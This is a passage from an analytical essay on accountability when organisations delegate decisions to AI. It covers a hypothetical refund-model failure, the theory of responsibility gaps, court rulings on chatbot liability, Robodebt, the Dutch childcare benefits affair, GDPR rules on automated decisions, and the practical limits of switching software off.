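The retailer can test how much local knowledge still matters by letting branch managers overrule the software and checking a sample of the results. If later evidence shows that the managers were right in 150 of 200 cases, they have knowledge that the software lacks, and the retailer can try to record it or leave those decisions with them. If they were right in only 60, local discretion over such claims is costing the retailer money. The retailer should repeat the test from time to time, because a new product or a new kind of fraud can make local knowledge valuable again.

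Managers may be reluctant to share their knowledge if they expect to lose their authority once the software has learned what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly warn that centralisation could weaken people's reasons to invest in their own skills. A retailer that wants branch managers to keep reporting what they notice could pay them for it, or guarantee that they will still make certain decisions.

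Head office can also lose control if an outside supplier runs the model. A supplier that can change the model without notice can alter refund decisions at all ten branches, regardless of who at the retailer has formal authority over them. The retailer can reduce this risk by requiring notice of changes and by keeping its records and instructions in a form that another supplier's model can use. A franchisee needs similar terms from its franchisor, particularly the right to keep its own customer data if it leaves.

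## Who answers when a delegated decision goes wrong

A supplier that can change a retailer's refund model without notice can cause losses that nobody at the retailer chose. Suppose the retailer tells its software to pay small claims that come with "proof of return". The old model accepted only a courier's scan of the parcel. On Monday the supplier installs a new version that also accepts a printed return label, which any customer can print without sending anything back. By Friday the software has wrongly approved 300 claims of £40 each, and a clerk has released the £12,000 in batches, spending a few seconds on each.

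### Four meanings of "responsible"

If the retailer's finance director asks who is responsible, she could be asking any of four questions.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Likely answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the loss? | Whose different action would have prevented it | The vendor, by changing the model, and the retailer, by writing a vague rule and not testing the new version |
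| Who is to blame? | Who knew or should have known, and could have acted | The vendor if it gave no warning, and the retailer's managers if they ignored one or signed a contract that required none |
| Who must explain? | Roles, contracts and legal duties | The retailer to its owners, and the vendor to the retailer |
| Who must pay? | Law, contracts and insurance | The retailer at first, though it may recover some of the money |

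The people who pay for a loss, cause it and deserve blame for it are often different. An insurer may pay for a loss it did nothing to cause. The clerk helped cause the retailer's loss, but she deserves little blame if her screen showed "proof of return: yes" for both labels and scanned parcels. Dismissing her would not help the retailer find out why the payments went wrong or recover any of the money.

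### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame when a delegated decision goes wrong. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. Someone who operates a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

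Machines that learn while in use fit neither rule. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator gave no such command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

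The refund case fits this argument poorly. The vendor installed the software's new rule, as the retailer had agreed it could, so the software did not learn the rule from experience. Neither company could have predicted each of the 300 payments, but both could have foreseen that a new version might read an instruction differently. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. A responsibility gap is more plausible when everyone has tested the software carefully and it still does something strange.

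Even then, the gap mainly concerns blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can make a company pay for harm that was not its fault. He notes that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

### Ethics sinks and moral crumple zones

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reply that responsibility goes missing because of how people design institutions and software. They call an arrangement an "ethics sink" when responsibility disappears because people wrongly assign it to an AI system. The retailer would create one by recording the loss as "AI error" and closing the file. They argue that holding the software responsible achieves nothing, because responsibility relies on a lasting aversion to punishment, and an operator can delete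 or rewrite anything in the software that resembles such an aversion.

Their framework for public bodies has three rules. Organisations should keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, make sure people can verify the system's work, and use AI only where it does not damage the organisation's legitimacy or long-term stability. People can verify the work without understanding the model's inner workings by comparing its inputs with its outputs. At the refund desk, someone could have tested the new version on old claims and seen that it paid for printed labels.

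This reply works well for the refund case, where the retailer could have bought a better contract and run a test. Schmitz and Bryson go further and claim that such checking is always feasible in a bureaucracy, as long as people can read its laws and decisions. But people can read a decision without being able to tell whether it is right. A clerk can read a refusal that blames a torn jacket on wear and have no way to find out how the jacket tore.

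Organisations can also place responsibility on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure that they could barely control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

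One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. Managers had also put up with a recurring blockage in the pipes for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless reported the accident mainly as human error.

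Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This is a less clear case because US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety management, so she may have deserved some blame and still received too large a share of it.

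The refund clerk is a clearer example. Her name is on every payment, so an investigation that starts from the approval log will reach her first. She could not have refused the update, and she had too little time and information to notice its effects. Of the three ideas, Elish's is the most useful to a manager, because it predicts who will be blamed if nobody assigns responsibility in advance.

### Named owners, usable records and matching powers

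The simplest remedy is to name an owner for each kind of decision. For example, one person would own refunds under £50 and another disputed claims. A single owner for all AI decisions would be too far from the refund desk to know what "proof of return" means there.

An owner also needs powers that match her responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson say that the people who answer for a system must have real discretion and something to lose. The clerk could be fired but has no discretion over the model, and the vendor's engineers, who do have it, don't answer to the retailer. The owner of small refunds should therefore be able to delay an update, pause payments and spend money on tests. If the vendor's contract lets it install updates at any time, the retailer must renegotiate before it can give her the power to delay them.

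She also needs records that let her reconstruct a decision. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire told ITPro that a record should cover who or what started the work, what evidence the system relied on, which tools it used, what it changed and which checks it passed. For the refund case, the record also needs the model's version. Suppose the software normally makes 400 mistakes in 8,000 small claims, but makes 700 in the week of the update. That could look like a bad week until she sorts the payments by model version and type of evidence and sees the problem with printed labels.

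Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) point out in *Redrawing the AI Map* that an agent may take different steps each time it receives the same request, so a record has to preserve the steps it took when it made the decision. Running the software again may not reproduce them, and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version by the time anyone investigates.

Testing the new version on old claims with known answers could have prevented most of the loss. The new version wrongly pays an extra 3.75 per cent of small claims (300 ÷ 8,000), so a test on 500 typical small claims would find about 19 extra mistakes. The test would cost £600 at the earlier figure of £1.20 per decision.

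### A duty on senior managers

A named owner in the middle of an organisation may not have the budget or the standing to stop a vendor. British financial regulation deals with a similar problem by making senior managers personally answerable. Since 2016, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and keep a map of who is responsible for what. If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager in charge of that area, but they must show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

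In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two main financial regulators, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 under the regime, after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier adequately.

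Under a similar duty, the retailer's operations director would have to show that she had asked for notice of updates, had them tested and capped total daily payments. She would not answer for every wrong refund. However, the duty could encourage managers to collect paperwork that protects them without making the software safer. Because no regulator supervises ordinary refunds, the retailer's board would have to enforce the duty.

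### How many organisations have these arrangements

The evidence is thin and mostly concerns the first remedy. A 2025 report from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI, according to ITPro. The other two-thirds may have only a chief AI officer rather than an owner for each kind of decision. Many of the office workers in Asana's survey did not know whom to contact about an AI problem, so even where an owner exists, staff may not know who it is.

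Neither source shows how many organisations could reconstruct a particular decision, or whether the people who own the decisions can stop a system. A company could quickly test whether it can reconstruct decisions by picking ten of last month's AI decisions at random and asking the owner of each to explain it from the records.

### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada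 refused.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Under that rule, a company that owes a customer a duty of care is liable if it carelessly makes a misleading statement and the customer loses money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

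The ruling depended on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care, so it does not make companies liable for all of their software's output. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough, or whether a disclaimer would have helped.

A small-claims decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but lawyers expect those courts to reason similarly. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts this in England, and Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, consider it plausible in South Africa, where no reported case has tested the point.

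A company might say that its chatbot had no authority to promise anything. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that this may not be enough, because even if the chatbot did not change the contract, the customer may still have reasonably relied on what it told her. The company may also have to find out whether other customers received the same wrong answer.

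A German court ruled similarly in 2026. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary from a technology consultancy, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable on 9 June for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. A higher court could still disagree.

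Both cases concern statements, but an agent can also move money or change records. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question in its title "wide open". The Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant did not answer it, because that case was about who had accessed Amazon's computers. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that others share the fault.

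None of this settles who bears the £12,000 loss. The customers who received the money lost nothing, so *Moffatt* does not help the retailer. English law usually lets a company reclaim money paid by mistake, but pursuing 300 people for £40 each could cost more than it brings in. The retailer could try to recover the money from the vendor instead, but Legal 500 lists the responsibility of outside AI suppliers among the questions courts have yet to resolve. The contract will probably matter most. If it caps the vendor's liability at one month's fees of £2,000, the retailer loses at least £10,000 even if the vendor is entirely to blame.

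Insurance could cover some of the rest. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the Lloyd's insurance market now offers cover for AI errors. A policy changes who pays, but the retailer still has to explain what happened, at least to make a claim.

### European product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive seems at first to cover the vendor's update, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that it introduces through an update. The directive treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also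 presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The refund case still falls outside the directive, which compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover companies' losses or purely financial losses. A customer could claim under it if an update to an AI-controlled heater started a fire in her home, but not if an update to refund software cost her £40.

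A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bringing fault-based claims. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims for purely financial losses therefore still depend mainly on the contract and on national law.

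### Outside checks on AI developers

The vendor may rent its model from one of a few large AI developers, whose internal controls neither the vendor nor the retailer can inspect. Outside auditors could inspect those controls for them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps political pressure.

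American states have also pursued outside checks, including Illinois with its bill SB 315 and California with a registry of auditors. A statute can impose penalties, unlike a voluntary accord, but a registry does not by itself oblige any developer to hire an auditor. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not require developers to undergo an audit or use an outside evaluator.

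An audit's value also depends on the auditor's access and independence. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, for example, so readers had to trust METR's judgement of evidence they could not see. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset its client.

Even an excellent audit of a developer would probably not have prevented the retailer's £12,000 loss. An auditor who checks whether a company can contain a dangerous model has no reason to check how that model interprets "proof of return", so the retailer would still have needed to run its own 500 test claims.

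### Will firms keep what they have to defend?

If responsibility is hard to pass on, that may also affect which work firms outsource. Klein and Wieczorek expected cheap coordination to break up large firms in fast-changing fields. Hydari and Muzaffar, writing in May 2026, accept that agents make it easier to assemble work from outside suppliers. But they argue that firms will keep control of the "accountability assets" they need to defend a decision and sign for it, such as evidence, review procedures and the right to approve.

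Their prediction depends on two things: how much it costs to check an output, and whether responsibility for it can pass to someone else through a warranty, certification or insurance. If checking is cheap and responsibility can move, firms will buy the work as a component. If either condition fails, they will keep control of the evidence and the approval. Applied to the refund desk, the theory gives roughly these results:

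| Work | Cost of checking | Can responsibility move? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a courier's scan | Low | Yes, through a warranty | Buy it from a supplier |
| Scoring the risk of fraud | Moderate | For the score, but not for the decision | Buy the score and decide in-house |
| Refusing a disputed claim | High | Hardly | Keep the evidence and approval in-house |

In financial auditing, for example, software from many suppliers can retrieve invoices and flag odd entries, but the auditor's conclusion is worthless without documented evidence and a professional who signs it. A firm can use an outside model without giving up control, as long as the records and the final decision stay with the firm.

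A firm that hands over such work without keeping control builds up what Hydari and Muzaffar call "rule debt". Its rules end up in informal instructions to agents, with no owner, version history or tests, and someone eventually has to find them and reconcile them with official policy. The refund desk's rule that only a courier's scan counted as proof of return was an extreme case. It depended on how the old model happened to read a phrase and was not written down anywhere, even in the software's instructions, so it disappeared when the vendor replaced the model.

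Hydari and Muzaffar have not tested the theory, and they present their examples as illustrations. They suggest measuring the time an expert needs to verify an output, the indemnities in contracts, and the number of undocumented instructions found in compliance audits. They also propose studying what firms do after liability or certification rules change. For example, if insurers began to cover wrongful refusals, retailers should outsource more of those decisions, but no more of the work that gained no new cover. If only the price of agents fell, and retailers outsourced hard-to-check decisions as readily as easy-to-check ones, that would be evidence against the theory.

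Researchers would have to define their categories before looking at the results. A firm can use outside computing and still count as keeping control, so almost any arrangement could otherwise seem to fit the theory. Contracts are also an awkward measure of whether a firm can transfer responsibility, since a firm that has already decided to outsource will negotiate the warranties it needs. A change in the law that firms did not choose would be better evidence.

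## Decisions about citizens and employees: legal authority, reasons and appeal

A retailer that keeps its evidence for refusing a refund can defend the refusal to an insurer or a court, and the customer can shop elsewhere next time. People have less choice when a tax office bills them or an employer dismisses them. They cannot pick another tax office, and a dismissed employee may lose their income before they can show that the decision was wrong.

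Decisions about citizens and employees need a legal basis as well as accuracy. A benefits agency may reclaim money only if a law allows it to, even if it has calculated the amount correctly. The decisions must also be contestable, which means that the person affected can learn the reasons for a decision and have it changed. The software that ranked the refund clerk last was accurate, since she closed only five claims an hour, but she was slow because she handled the torn-jacket disputes. If her employer dismissed her because of the ranking, she could correct the mistake only if someone told her that the ranking was the reason and someone with the power to reinstate her was willing to listen.

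The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes an agency makes. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and gets 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, wrong. If one in twenty of the people affected appeals and all of them win, the agency sees 500 reversals, or 0.05 per cent of its decisions. It could easily conclude that its error rate is a twentieth of the true rate.

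### From the counter to the system designers

Officials have traditionally had some discretion, or freedom to choose within the rules. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to that discretion when Dutch agencies computerised. Officials who awarded student grants used to judge each applicant's means personally. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a grant to a student he had seen arriving by car.

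Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the decision on the screen, and after a new law in 1986 the computer decided and printed the result. A person looked at an application only if the student objected. Traffic fines changed in a similar way in 1990, when cameras and a central computer took over from police officers who could let a driver off with a warning.

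Bovens and Zouridis argue that officials' discretion moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT experts who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to connect. For example, the designers of the student grant system built in their own reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every case the system handles, not just the cases of one official.

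This helped students and drivers somewhat, since having a car could not count against an applicant under the computerised system. But the new system also made no exception for good excuses. Before the new law, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if a driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Partly automated offices may be worse than fully manual or fully automated ones. In research that Bovens and Zouridis cite, most errors occurred where software gave officials incomplete support and they relied on it too heavily.

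As remedies, they proposed reviewing the software before new rules take effect, giving the public access to its decision trees, and adding hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result. They expected full automation mainly in large agencies that apply "if this, then that" rules. Language models can also apply vaguely worded rules, so that limit probably matters less now.

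### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's welfare agency began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on it in 2023. In its main automated form, the scheme worked like this:

1. Software compared a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, with the income she had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight.
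2. If the two did not match, the agency sent her a letter asking her to explain the difference online.
3. If she did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the software spread her yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.
4. It recalculated her benefits from those averages and charged her the difference.

The third step produced false debts. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming benefits.

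Staff used to ask employers for the missing details before they raised a debt. The scheme dropped most of that work and left people to disprove debts that were sometimes several years old. Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention that the law would need to change.

Appeals failed less obviously, because a person could win her own case while the software went on applying the same rule to everyone else. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The agency neither challenged these rulings in court nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not learn from them.

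The scheme ended after Deanna Amato went to the Federal Court. The government had taken her tax refund to pay a supposed debt. In November 2019 it stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that her debt was invalid. In a later class action, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The commission also heard about people who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

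The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay A$475 million more. The commission recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, give them a clear route to review, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. The government accepted nearly all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but this did not by itself make them law.

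### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model considered whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials could not see why the model had given someone a high score.

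People made the decisions that ruined families. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of her costs had to repay a whole year's allowance. If she had received €10,000 and could document only €800 of the €1,000 she was supposed to contribute herself, she had to repay all €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents grossly negligent, which barred them from paying in instalments. The authority identified many victims without the model, for example when investigators stopped payments to all the clients of a childminding agency.

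*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch parliamentary committee, blamed nearly every institution that could have stopped the childcare benefits scandal. Parliament had passed a harsh law, ministers had pressed for tough action on fraud, and the country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority, and one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised it to compensate a group of parents, but it did not follow her advice.

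Journalists, two persistent members of parliament and a lawyer for the parents eventually exposed the affair. The court abandoned its all-or-nothing reading in October 2019, and the government resigned in January 2021. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. By 2025 close to 70,000 had applied for redress, and the government had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. In 2020 the Netherlands added a hardship clause to the law on these allowances, 18 years after Bovens and Zouridis recommended such clauses. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

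### What carries over to AI agents

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch model only produced a score. Neither system pursued a goal or chose its own steps as an AI agent does, so the two cases provide little evidence about how often a current agent would make mistakes.

These cases reveal more about the organisations around the software. In both countries the agency acted on weak evidence and then made the person disprove it. An AI agent could do this faster, by writing the letter, reading the reply and starting recovery in the same afternoon. Both agencies also carried on despite early warnings from people who understood the law.

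An agent could read payslips and write to employers, which would remove the main practical reason for averaging. But its mistakes could be harder to trace to a common cause. Once lawyers knew about the averaging rule, they could challenge it for everyone at once. An agent that weighs each case slightly differently may give a thousand people plausible refusals with no visible rule behind them. The agency would have to compare similar cases, and let outsiders compare them, to discover that it was treating a group unfairly.

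### When the law requires a human

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

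Organisations could try to get around this by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Dutch risk scores might count as decisions under this reasoning, although a national court would have to examine how much weight officials gave them.

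In February 2025 the court ruled on the right to an explanation, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

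Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, if they inform the person affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Most of the protection now comes after the decision rather than before it, so more depends on whether people know they can object.

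California's legislature, by contrast, passed a bill, SB 7, that would have banned employers from relying only on AI to decide to fire someone. When an employer relied mainly on the software, a human reviewer would have had to gather other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, and a successor, SB 947, followed in 2026. California's privacy regulations do define human involvement in employment decisions, and employers must comply with those provisions from January 2027.

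| Source of the rule | What counts as real human involvement |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as European regulators interpret it | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data |
| SCHUFA ruling | A later human signature is not enough if the decision draws strongly on the score |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling | Sets no new test, but gives people the explanation they need to challenge a result |
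| British act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, taking into account how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can define this further |
| California's privacy regulations | Someone who can interpret the output analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision |

Suppose the refund desk's software lists ten clerks for dismissal and a manager approves the list in five minutes. She has authority, but she has looked only at the ranking, so she would fail the European and Californian tests and probably the British one. She would do better if she read each clerk's file, noticed who handled the torn jackets and could keep that clerk without justifying it to her own boss. Neither these rules nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum time per case.

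### Who oversees agents inside public bodies

When a law requires human oversight, agencies have to provide it within their existing structures. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. Most of these agencies supervised AI through units set up for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility. Only one official mentioned a dedicated AI body with formal authority.

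These units typically became involved when something changed, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data. They generally did not monitor a system after approving it. Some could veto projects, and relations with project teams were often so hostile that teams cut back their plans before asking for approval. Officials who worked in mixed groups of technical, legal and operational staff reported better results.

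An approval at the start suits software that stays the same afterwards. An agent can take new steps every day and cross departmental boundaries, so Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents must do much of the supervision themselves, with some central coordination. They offer three design principles:

- Build monitoring tools so that either outside technical teams or subject experts can use them. A benefits officer should be able to check a decision without reading a log of software calls.
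- Where public servants supervise an agent as it works, design the screens with them and in their language. Accuracy scores do not tell an officer whether this family qualifies.
- Plan for old systems. Some steps may still happen on paper or in a database that the agent cannot see, so the work needs a point at which a person takes over.

The third principle is easy to underrate. If a parent sends a receipt by post and nobody scans it, an AI agent won't find it and may treat her as if she has no receipt.

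The six officials all came from one country and from a course that Schmitz coordinated, so they cannot represent public administration in general. The study did not test the principles. Its account of approval followed by silence matches Robodebt, where the agency had little reason to look again once the scheme was running. The officials described already overworked colleagues who saw supervising imperfect software as another burden, so the plan to have them do more of it needs a budget.

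### AI ministers and AI-drafted laws

Governments have announced much more delegation to AI than they have demonstrated. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement and said it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with a human. In the months after the announcement, the government published no tender that Diella had decided alone. In December 2025 prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders, which shows why it matters who controls the system's instructions.

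The United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 to help draft and revise laws with AI. The government forecast that this could make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. It also announced that an AI system would become a non-voting adviser to the cabinet from January 2026. According to public descriptions, the software suggests changes to laws, and people still adopt them. This can still shift real authority, because ministers who see only the amendments the system proposes may never consider others.

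### Does AI wear institutions down?

Hartzog and Silbey would expect such plans to do harm even if the software worked. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) argues that AI's design damages institutions like the law, universities and the press in three ways. People lose expertise when they hand skilled work to machines. Automation removes the moments when someone might stop, object or revise a rule. And people who deal with machines instead of each other lose the trust and shared purpose that institutions depend on.

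Hartzog and Silbey imagine that a tax office bills a taxpayer $100,000 based on its AI system's output, and nobody can tell her why. They call the bill illegitimate even if the sum is right, because she cannot judge whether the office would treat someone else the same way. They also cite reports that Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration, has invented studies.

Robodebt supports the second part of their argument. Staff who phoned employers had a chance to notice that a debt made no sense, and the scheme removed most of those calls. But officials could have explained the averaging in one sentence, so its secrecy was their choice, not a result of the technology. The Dutch affair fits the argument less well. One footnote in the paper repeats a claim that AI falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents, which overstates the model's role. Human judges upheld the harshest rule for years,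 and reporters, lawyers and members of parliament ended it. Institutions that Hartzog and Silbey consider doomed were damaged but recovered enough to correct the mistake.

Andrew Perlman, a law school dean who drafted his reply with the help of an AI system, asks what AI is being compared with. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI help may be no help. Reviewing the exchange for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, Paul Horwitz reads Perlman as weighing harms against benefits, and Hartzog and Silbey as urging precaution because the damage could be irreversible. He also notes that trust in institutions was falling long before AI. That history weakens the claim that AI is the cause, though it could also mean that institutions are now less able to withstand a bad system.

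Schmitz and Bryson are more hopeful because they compare an AI system in a public office to the structure of the office itself, such as its hierarchy, forms and procedures. These shape what officials can do without being responsible for anything, and AI systems could similarly serve as the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of a bureaucracy. Schmitz and Bryson reject the idea that such a system is simply a tool, since it is too general and works too independently, and the idea that it is a moral subject that could take the blame.

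Robodebt fits this description well. Its income averaging was a change in procedure carried out by computer, and treating it as a change in procedure would have raised the question of whether the law allowed it, which officials avoided. A change in decision software should get the same legal scrutiny as a change in the agency's rules.

Schmitz and Bryson also see a risk, which their comparison could hide, in replacing many officials with one system. A bureaucracy needs to keep government stable as well as carry out laws, and it can do so partly because officials have different moral outlooks, and some of them question an instruction or report a wrong. A single system would remove that variety. But the two scandals suggest that variety is not enough. Australian frontline staff warned their managers about false debts, and Palmen put her advice in writing, but they lacked the power to make anyone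 act on it.

The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, and notes that what these technologies leave out of their summaries can decide who wins and who loses. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, standard grades made grain easier to trade, but they also let the owners of grain elevators profit by mixing better grain into worse. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how.

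Robodebt is almost a textbook case of this, because a yearly total leaves out when a person earned her money, and her benefit depended on that timing. The essay also cites Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observe that an official can use an unusual case to refine her understanding of a policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned. Even with a better algorithm, somebody would still have to decide how many honest families an agency may burden to catch one fraudster. The essay argues that no method of optimisation can make that choice between competing goals.

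This view explains how the errors arose better than it explains why they lasted. The Australian agency had received the tribunal's rulings, and no loss of detail prevented it from reading them. The comparison with the farmers is more useful for decisions made by language models. People caught by Robodebt could say what was wrong once they learned about the averaging. Someone refused by a language model may not be able to, so the explanation that the EU court required in 2025 would help her more than a second official who sees only the same summary.

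## Taking authority back

A successful appeal corrects only one decision, so when software keeps getting a whole class of decisions wrong, the organisation may have to take that work away from it. Cancelling an agent's permissions takes seconds, but the work still has to be done. If the retailer switches off its refund software on a Monday, somebody has to settle the 10,000 claims that come in that week.

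### How an off switch becomes useless

Suppose the software settles 8,000 of those claims a week and ten clerks settle the rest, at 200 each. Replacing the software would take another 40 clerks. Shortly after the handover, the people who used to do the work still work elsewhere in the company and could come back. On the earlier figures, a clerk's decision costs £2.80 more than the software's, so settling the 8,000 claims by hand would add £22,400 a week.

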